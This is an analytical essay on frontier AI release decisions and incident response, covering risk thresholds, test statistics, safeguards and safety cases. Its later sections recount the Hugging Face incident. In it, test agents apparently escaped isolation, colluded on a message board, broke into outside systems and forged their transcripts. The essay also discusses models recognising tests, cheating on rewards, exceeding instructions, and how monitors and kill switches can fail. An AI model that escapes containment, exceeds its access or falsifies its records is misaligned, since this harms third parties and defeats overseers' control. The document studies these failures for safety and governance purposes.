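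A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

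Words like "meaningful" leave a lot to judgement, as does the choice of what to compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. If a competitor's model already gives attackers the same help, Meta could conclude that its own adds nothing, while OpenAI would still have to count that help. Meta's comparison is closer to the actual effect of one more release. But if every developer used it, the first dangerous release would let all the others release similar models, and none of them would have a reason to be the first to withdraw its model.

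Comparing each model only with its predecessor has a similar defect, because small changes can add up to a large one without any single change looking alarming. Comparing every model with the same fixed baseline avoids this.

A developer also has to decide who bears the burden of proof when tests cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the Wingspread group wanted, but a developer that cannot meet it may still release the model with stronger protections.

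### Testing for dangerous abilities

A model may be capable of more than it shows in testing. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, browses the web and operates software on a user's behalf. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, treats the test results as a lower bound on its capabilities, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. To get closer to the upper limit, OpenAI tested a "helpful-only" version trained not to refuse dangerous requests.

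The results were mixed. The model did better than its predecessors at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but it scored below the median expert. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience, but found that it still gave wrong details that could set a less experienced person back by months.

Test conditions affected some results. Because the model could look up answers online, it might score well without reasoning through a problem. But while SecureBio, a biosecurity group, was testing the model for OpenAI, the product suddenly began to answer after one short step, and its scores fell below those of an older model. Anyone who saw only the scores might have mistaken this change in the product for a lack of ability.

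A close release decision can also depend on the statistics without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer asks 40 novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Six of the 20 who use the model succeed, as do three of the 20 who don't. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points lower with the model to 40 points higher.

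A developer that demands proof of danger will treat the model as below the threshold because the trial found no significant effect. A precautionary developer looks at the upper end of the range. If it set the threshold at an improvement of 25 points, the trial has not ruled out an effect that large, so it applies the stronger safeguards or runs a larger trial. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to between 7 and 23 points, and the developer could conclude that the model helps but stays below the threshold.

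### What a clean test record allows

Developers also test how often a model misbehaves, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When testers see no failures, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/*n* for large *n*.

After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but testers cannot tell that from these runs. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean runs, equal to three days of public use.

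Small tests can't rule out high failure rates. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks in which it might have shared private data by mistake, and it passed all eight. A model that fails 31% of such tasks would still pass all eight about one time in 20. This doesn't mean that ChatGPT agent was careless, and OpenAI had other protections, such as requiring users to confirm important actions. But the eight successes alone could not have justified releasing it.

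The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. If testers run 100 prompts 100 times each, and the model treats a given prompt the same way every time, they have in effect run only 100 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or up to three million failures a day. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in its error ranges, which captured variation between attempts at the same problem but not all the variation between problems.

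The assumption that test conditions match real use is a more serious problem. Suppose a model handles 100 million conversations a day, 1% of them are much longer than any the testers tried, and the model fails in 1% of those. It would then fail 10,000 times a day, and tests on short conversations would not reveal these failures, however many were run. Attackers also deliberately make real use differ from the tests, because they search for prompts that cause failures and share the ones that work. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, adds that testing AI agents one at a time does not always predict what they will do in a group.

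A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test, and then even a perfect record shows little about how it behaves elsewhere. One remedy is to make tests resemble real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes forecasting misbehaviour by simulating how the company's staff use its programming tool, Codex. This brings the tests closer to real use for programming inside OpenAI, but customers will use the model in other ways.

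How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the harm. A developer can tolerate 30,000 clumsy email drafts a day. For a failure that society could accept no more than once in ten years, the same arithmetic requires about a trillion test runs without a failure. Testing alone can't provide that assurance, so the developer has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that something else would prevent the harm. If it can show neither, a precautionary decider plans for the upper bound on the failure rate and limits how many people can use the model.

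### Judging the safeguards

Once a developer decides that a model may have a dangerous ability, the safeguards have to work. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous biological requests and added two automated monitors. One detects conversations about biology, and the other checks whether an answer is too dangerous to show.

The published results allow a rough estimate of how well these layers work together. On difficult prompts written by experienced testers with doctorates, the model itself responded safely 87.9% of the time. The first monitor caught 96% of biological content, and the second caught 83.8% of dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the layers fail independently, about 2.4% of the hardest requests get past all of them. If the prompts that get past the model also get past the monitors, the figure could be as high as 12%. Both figures are only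 illustrative because OpenAI tested each layer on different material.

At a rate of 2.4%, an attacker who keeps trying would get a dangerous answer about once in 42 attempts. OpenAI's defence therefore depends heavily on noticing the attempts. It expected that an attacker would have to probe the model for weeks or months to cause harm, giving the company time to find and close the account. A reviewer should check how quickly OpenAI closes such accounts and how easily the attacker can open another.

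Stricter monitors also block legitimate work. About a third of the answers the second monitor flagged in the hard test were acceptable. OpenAI responded by building a trusted access programme, through which vetted researchers in fields such as biodefence can get more detailed answers.

When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025, it aimed to stop "universal" jailbreaks, methods that reliably defeat a model's protections across many dangerous requests, rather than every isolated slip. It expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to use them to train better filters. To protect the model's weights, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day could leave, a thief would need 100 days to steal them. Anthropic designed these controls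 mainly against skilled criminals and other attackers outside governments, so they offer less assurance against a hostile state.

When the evidence about safeguards is unclear, a precautionary decision-maker counts only protection that someone has tested against a determined attacker, and assumes that layers of safeguards may fail together until there is evidence that they don't.

### Writing the safety case

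A safety case explains why a release is acceptable, which test scores and a list of safeguards do not do. Aviation and nuclear companies write safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers do the same. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the argument to a given context, so a safety case for a customer-service chatbot does not cover the same model when it controls a computer.

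OpenAI's report on ChatGPT agent contains the outline of a safety case. The company made three claims:

- Users cannot cause severe harm through the routes it identified.
- If a dangerous answer gets through, staff will detect the misuse before it leads to severe harm.
- Security controls further reduce the risk that somebody steals the version that does not refuse.

Anyone who doubts the conclusion can now challenge a particular claim. For instance, the first claim covers only the routes that OpenAI and its advisers thought of, and the second depends on how fast the staff respond.

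Laying out the argument also shows how many claims it depends on. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. Backup claims help, but only if they don't share a weakness. For example, a model that learns to hide its intentions could defeat both behavioural tests and monitors that read its reasoning.

Developers once treated safety cases as documents to write before release. But the incidents of 2026 happened mostly during training and testing, and the UK government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were emerging earlier, during development. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major run of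 reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour.

The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should review training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. They should also track whether models recognise tests, stop work if this passes a set limit, and keep tamper-proof records of what the models did. Monitoring should alert a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous run. OpenAI also wants staff to write dissents before a run describing how it could go wrong.

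These guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. For later steps, OpenAI relies on safety reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and again before outsiders can. OpenAI bases each review on different protections. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. As more people gain access, it depends more on the model's own good behaviour. This order makes sense, but it means that when a model is most widely used, OpenAI relies more on its good behaviour, which is the quality tests measure least reliably.

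Mowshowitz judged in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full. He doubted they would amount to a real safety case for a far more intelligent system, and he worried about arguments that work through a list of known risks. Decision-makers taking a precautionary approach can reduce the danger of an incomplete list by asking people outside the project to look for missing risks and by treating an unfinished safety case as a reason to wait.

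### Deciding who signs

A safety case needs a reviewer who can reject it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. For training runs, the 2026 guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the decision does not rest with one level of management.

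The arrangement for stage reviews is looser. OpenAI wrote in November that the advisory group "may" review these decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it sees. If the board's committee hears about a dispute after the launch, it can criticise the decision but may not be able to undo its effects.

Signatories will sometimes disagree because the evidence is unclear. A precautionary developer lets any one of them hold the release until somebody has answered the objection in writing. This gives each signatory considerable power, and a stubborn or mistaken one could delay a useful model. The developer can limit such delays by setting a deadline for the answer and letting the board settle the dispute. In the meantime, the developer keeps to the option that is easier to reverse.

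### Four release decisions

Once the case is approved, the developer chooses between full release, staged release and no release. If doubts remain, a developer following the precautionary principle stages the release when the possible harm is limited, easy to detect, reversible and quick to learn from. Otherwise, it holds the model back until tests or safeguards improve. Anthropic and OpenAI have made four well-known decisions of this kind.

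| Model | What the developer knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | It had not determined whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold | Released it generally with stronger safeguards |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | It had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, but earlier models were close | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The model was much better at hacking | Gave access only to approved organisations |
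| GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | The model was less honest and more likely to exceed its instructions than its predecessor | Cancelled the release |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had decided Claude Opus 4's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but began preparing them because it expected that a later model soon might. It then launched Opus 4 with the protections while it was still studying whether the model required them, and said that it might relax them if the model did not. It also ruled out a need for the next, stricter level. Anthropic had some evidence of danger. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that Opus 4 advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models did, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.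 The protections took only moderate extra computing power and occasionally blocked a legitimate question, so their burden was small compared with the harm they addressed.

OpenAI reasoned in much the same way about ChatGPT agent, but put more stress on the accumulation of small steps. Its previous models had been on the edge of the High threshold, and it thought a series of minor improvements could push a model over the threshold without any one of them proving it. An OpenAI employee said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such protections, according to Fortune (2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on biological as well as nuclear dangers, praised the decision as a good example for other developers. OpenAI soon took the same approach to GPT-5's reasoning model. By December 2025 it was planning as though every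 new model might pose a high cybersecurity risk, according to Bloomberg (Coulton, 2025).

In both cases, uncertainty led the developer to add safeguards but did not delay the release for long, if at all. OpenAI's own figures suggest that it would have been hard to show the model was safe with those safeguards, as the Wingspread standard requires.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview. Citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave the model only to selected organisations, to use in securing their software. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* treats this as a refusal to release the model publicly. It was also a staged release of the kind Steel's efficiency test favours, because defenders could benefit from the model while most attackers had no access to it. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards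 that sent some requests to a weaker model.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was different because the company had measured the faults directly. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and described a trade-off. A model that respects every limit may give up at the first obstacle, and GPT-6.1 had improved on this kind of "laziness". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so skipping one version probably set it back less than it would have in a slower year.

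OpenAI planned to train the same base model further. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar scores are a bad sign, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. Barez and Baronchelli both noted in September that OpenAI had disclosed little about the cancelled model's faults, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed to meet.

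The two strictest decisions followed the clearest test results, but OpenAI once stopped work on weaker evidence. In August 2026, it paused internal activity on Astra because the model "may" have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, and it kept the pause in place while it moved the work to more secure systems. The developers chose to announce all of these cases. If a company had equally unclear evidence and quietly classed its model as below the threshold, the public would probably never hear about it.

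### Who controls the threshold

The main weakness of this process is that the developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and can change the threshold later. A company that wants to launch can stay within its own rule by interpreting "meaningful help" in its own favor or testing the model less thoroughly. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

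All twelve developers reserve the right to update their frameworks. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, as its models were reaching the Critical level, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. It was tightening its controls at the time, so the revision may have made the policy stricter. But a company could also loosen a rule that was about to block a launch, and Obsolete accused Anthropic of retreating from an earlier commitment when it released Claude Opus 4.

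Existing rules only slightly limit how developers set their risk thresholds. California's law requires large developers to publish the thresholds they choose, and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to define their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

Developers reply that nobody else knows the models well enough, and that thresholds written before an ability exists are partly guesses, which they must be able to correct. They can also point to decisions such as the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models that September. These decisions show that a company can apply a standard against its commercial interest, but not that it would do so when a competitor was ahead or the evidence was less clear.

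OpenAI has also partly accepted the criticism and has called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a later proposal by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for thresholds that all developers would share. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first would concern whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argue that common rules would keep careful companies from falling behind careless ones. Barez welcomes the prospect of companies agreeing to slow down but fears they will shape the rules for their own benefit. The AI Security Institute wants to help develop shared practices without imposing requirements, so for now companies decide whether to adopt those practices.

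A developer can limit its own discretion without waiting for regulators. Before a model exists, it could publish each threshold and the test result that would count as crossing it. If it later loosened a threshold, it could apply the change only to models whose training had not yet begun, which would stop it from rewriting the rule to fit a finished model.

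## Detecting, stopping and learning from incidents

A developer that cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, keeps the model from the public but may still run it internally. The best-documented incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

A developer therefore needs a procedure that covers its own tests as well as its products:

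1. Notice the signal, whether it comes from an automated monitor, an employee or a customer.
2. Escalate it to someone who can judge it and has the power to act.
3. Stop the model or limit what it can reach.
4. Preserve the evidence before repairs destroy it.
5. Investigate the causes, including why earlier checks missed the problem.
6. Change the practice that allowed it.
7. Tell the people affected, and anyone else who may have the same problem.

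When users complained about the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI withdrew it within days. In 2026, its staff noticed signs of trouble three times before the attack on Hugging Face, but no one who would have stopped the tests saw all the signs together.

### Three warnings before the attack

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to test what its models could do without their usual safeguards. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer, but more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports these figures from an outside review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit.

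The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, published on August 26.

| Date | What people saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know what the team had seen |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious traffic, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
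| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | It did not notice |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
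| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to the agents and to stolen Hugging Face credentials | It stopped the tests and contacted Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI had received its first warning about six weeks before the attack and its last one six days before. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI realised it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI made its role public the next day, July 21.

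### Why nobody joined the signals up

OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But one team had seen message-board activity in May, and the responders on June 27 had identified the board. OpenAI was still reviewing the reasons in August, so any explanation is partly inference.

The people who saw the signals were probably looking for different things. The July responders dealt competently with an outage and a break-in, closing the weaknesses they found and reporting a flaw to the software's maker. But a team that treats an event as a break-in asks how the intruder got in, and may not ask why a model under test was behaving like one. OpenAI acknowledged that agents' behaviour does not always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents.

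ExploitGym is meant to make models hack, so suspicious traffic from it may have looked like a harmless part of the test, much as O-ring damage came to seem normal at NASA.

Staff also seem to have lacked clear authority. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. If these rules had existed in June, the on-call staff would have had a firmer basis for deciding what to do than their own judgement of one alert.

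OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with knowledge of what the agents did.

A company can underestimate a risk when each team sees only one warning sign, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that agents have found a way out of a test, and that each of three warning signs is ten times as likely if they have. A team that sees one sign should put the chance at about 9%, and might reasonably let an expensive run continue. Someone who sees all three should put it at about 91%. This assumes that the signs are independent, but a hacking test could produce several of them for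 the same harmless reason. However, OpenAI's real warning signs were stronger than those in the example, because two of them included the message board.

A developer can reduce this problem by recording every report about a model in one log and making one person responsible for reading it. Whoever opened the July 5 incident would then have found the entries from May and June under the same test or the same model.

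### Stopping the agents and keeping the evidence

When OpenAI rebuilt the service after July 5, it wiped the message board. It had preserved the old storage, so investigators could recover the evidence later, but no one could come across the board by chance any more. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but it restarted the tests before its leaders understood what the agents had been doing. The agents had internet access again by July 8, a day after the tests resumed. A safer rule would require a developer to explain the behaviour, as well as repair the weaknesses, before restarting.

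OpenAI understood the situation on July 20 but needed days to stop everything. It reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on July 29, staff found another version still running. OpenAI locked the models away instead of deleting them, so they remain available for study.

Unlike a chemical leak, an AI agent can alter the evidence about what it did. About 7% of the transcripts the outside reviewers evaluated contained successful forgeries, which made it look as if an agent had run a different command from the one it actually ran. The reviewers thought the forgery was small in scale. In a post that October, METR recommended that developers protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. In practice, this means sending the records somewhere the agents cannot reach.

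### Investigating the causes

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to its own test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded them for similar kinds of cheating. When OpenAI ran the test with the software and instructions that it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

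These findings suggest different fixes. If impossible tasks were the main cause, the developer can remove them or reward models for stopping. If training taught the models to cheat, they may cheat on other tasks too, and fixing this test will not help. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that one bad action does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer, because closer study of past cases has mostly turned up innocent explanations. However, some of OpenAI's agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a real company, probably without authorisation, and carried on, while others refused to take part.

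Initial explanations of an incident can be wrong. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers, but after six days at OpenAI's offices, the METR and Redwood reviewers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. In a *New York Times* article republished by The Indian Express, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team's view had changed greatly during the visit, and that it did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

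### Who investigated OpenAI

OpenAI invited the three reviewers and set the terms of their review. They could study the agents' records only in its offices. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). They could not run the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents, and they had to use AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called that AI analysis "very credulous" because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed it.

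Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that a company with much at stake decided who the investigators were and what they saw. The choice of dates to review matters most for judging OpenAI as an organisation. The warnings of late May, June 27 and July 5 came before July 7, and the reviewers did not examine how OpenAI's staff responded to them. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why nobody connected the warnings. The dates also excluded the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, thinks was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face.

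OpenAI can fairly reply that it did more than it had to. Platformer points out that nothing required it to publish so much detail, and the Institute for Law & AI found it far from clear that state reporting laws covered the breach. OpenAI invited the reviewers back twice and supported publishing their 91-page report, and METR accepted no payment for the work. A company that received only criticism for being this open might be less open next time.

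But a developer can offer investigators more, as Anthropic did after its own incidents. It signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The results will show whether METR gets as much access in practice as the agreement promises.

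On July 28, before its review at OpenAI began, METR had proposed that developers systematically record misbehaviour by their agents and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst cases. Investigators would ask which models were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

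To answer these questions, the researchers would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts first. The review at OpenAI is closer to that first stage than to a full investigation.

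### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now runs its monitors on all trial-and-error training and all tests in which its more capable models use tools. Under a new rule described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has broken a critical security limit, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

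This rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27, the run continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with an equally serious alert would stop unless staff could show that the alert was mistaken. The rule is precautionary in the strict sense, and a mistaken pause does little harm because staff can restart the run.

The two half-hours could still leave agents running for about an hour after a monitor detects the problem. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days of the attack, or roughly 290 an hour. Stopping the agents within an hour of detection would have prevented most of the damage, but faster agents might do as much damage in much less time.

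The rule may not last if there are too many false alarms. Suppose the monitors check 100,000 runs a day and wrongly raise a severe alert on one in 10,000. Staff would get ten false alerts a day, and if they could clear only eight in time, they would pause two harmless runs. If a real emergency happened once a month, staff would see about 300 false alerts for each real one, and would be under pressure to clear alerts quickly or make the monitors less sensitive. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the alert.

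*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs that OpenAI introduced in November. Each job gets an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, all requests are refused, so an attacker cannot bypass a stop by disabling Control Room.

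The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor decides to stop the job. In June, OpenAI had not made that decision, so a faster switch would not have helped. Control Room would have been more useful in late July, when staff were still finding copies of the model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system, and no figures for how often staff have used it or how many false alerts led to a stop.

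There is some evidence that the monitoring works. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian article in The Insider, reports that a research model gained limited internet access in September and that, according to OpenAI, a monitor detected it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until October 1 and resumed it without internet access. It now also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the new containment. But METR reported in October that employees of METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents after attacking it for three weeks.

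### Incidents at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure was useful to other companies because they were running similar tests. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which the company found by searching its own records. Anthropic encouraged other developers to make similar searches.

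The Claude incidents looked similar to OpenAI's but had a different cause. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access in that case. Meta reported a smaller incident with its agents, and Google confirmed that one of its Gemini models had entered other companies' systems during testing.

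There were signs of the problem before these cases. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Agents escaped from test environments, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. By late May, OpenAI's staff therefore had reason to take an agent's unexpected internet access seriously.

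### What aviation does with near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about their approach to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

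American aviation now has a channel for such warnings, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can all report to it, and they are promised anonymity and waived penalties except for accidents and crimes. NASA's analysts read the reports and publish a newsletter and a searchable database. They also alert the organisations that can remove a hazard, but cannot force anyone to act.

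A similar scheme for AI could take reports from developers' staff and from the businesses that use their models. If one had existed in May, the OpenAI team that saw an agent reach the internet could have filed a report, and other developers might have checked their tests two months before OpenAI's disclosure. The scheme could also take reports from people outside the industry, such as a pharmacist who corrects an AI assistant's wrong dose.

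The scheme would be harder to run for AI developers than for airlines. Pilots mainly fear the regulator, but an engineer at an AI company may fear her employer more, because describing a model's behaviour to outsiders could breach her contract. The developer would have to agree in advance which facts she may report. Anonymity would also be weaker, since only a few companies train the most capable models and the details of a test might reveal which company was involved. The scheme could publish the type of failure without naming the model or the task.

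The line aviation draws at accidents would help settle a dispute about liability. Companies that expect lawsuits have a reason to keep quiet. In September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access rather than damages, according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit. Senator Josh Hawley, who is investigating the incident, wants developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Under aviation's rule, a developer could face claims for harm to a company such as Hugging Face, while the developer's staff would still be protected for reporting a failure that hurt nobody.

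METR (2026) voluntarily disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts with AI companies in March and used a substantial amount of credit, and that others had probed its systems in May without reaching internal data. It called both events near misses and increased its spending on security. Some might count the theft as an incident, since METR lost money.

### What a rising count means

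Stanford University's AI Index recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55% (Wray, 2026). In *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards*, Wray, who advises companies on AI governance, takes the rise as evidence that safeguards are falling behind. They may be, but the number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often its use causes harm, and what share of the harm people report.

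If people reported 20% of incidents in 2024 and 31% in 2025, the recorded total would rise by 55% without any increase in harm. If they reported the same share each year while the use of AI doubled, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would reflect a real 55% rise in incidents, but the risk per use would have fallen by about 22%. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan expect more incidents as agents spread, so a developer that wants to show its agents are getting safer has to publish how much people use them.

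Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly developers search. Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts from its hacking tests and reported three incidents. When it looked again, it found a fourth that the first search had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine, then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more. A developer that never searched could report none. METR's count of 44 incidents has a similar bias, because it makes the four companies that opened their records look worse than any company that did not.

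Severe harm to outsiders is harder to miss or hide than a strange test result, so a rise in severe cases is better evidence that AI is doing more damage. Within one developer, near-miss reports should rise at first as staff begin to trust the reporting system, so an early increase can be a good sign.

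## Weighing what caution costs: slower innovation and lost ground to competitors

When a monitor stops a test and staff take a day to explain the alert, the developer loses a day of research, and anyone waiting for the result waits a day longer. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its stricter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its most advanced research. Some of these losses fall on the company and some on the public, and people who argue about caution often have different ones in mind.

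### The people whom caution fails

Suppose a developer holds back a model for six months because it sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. If it had released the model and a patient had died from following that advice, the family would probably have sued. But the model might also have spotted cancers that doctors missed. The patients who die of those cancers never learn that a model could have helped, so nobody complains about the delay. The economist Milton Friedman made this argument about drug regulators in the 1970s. Officials have a personal reason to delay, he argued, because approving a harmful drug puts them in the newspapers, while delaying a good one rarely draws criticism.

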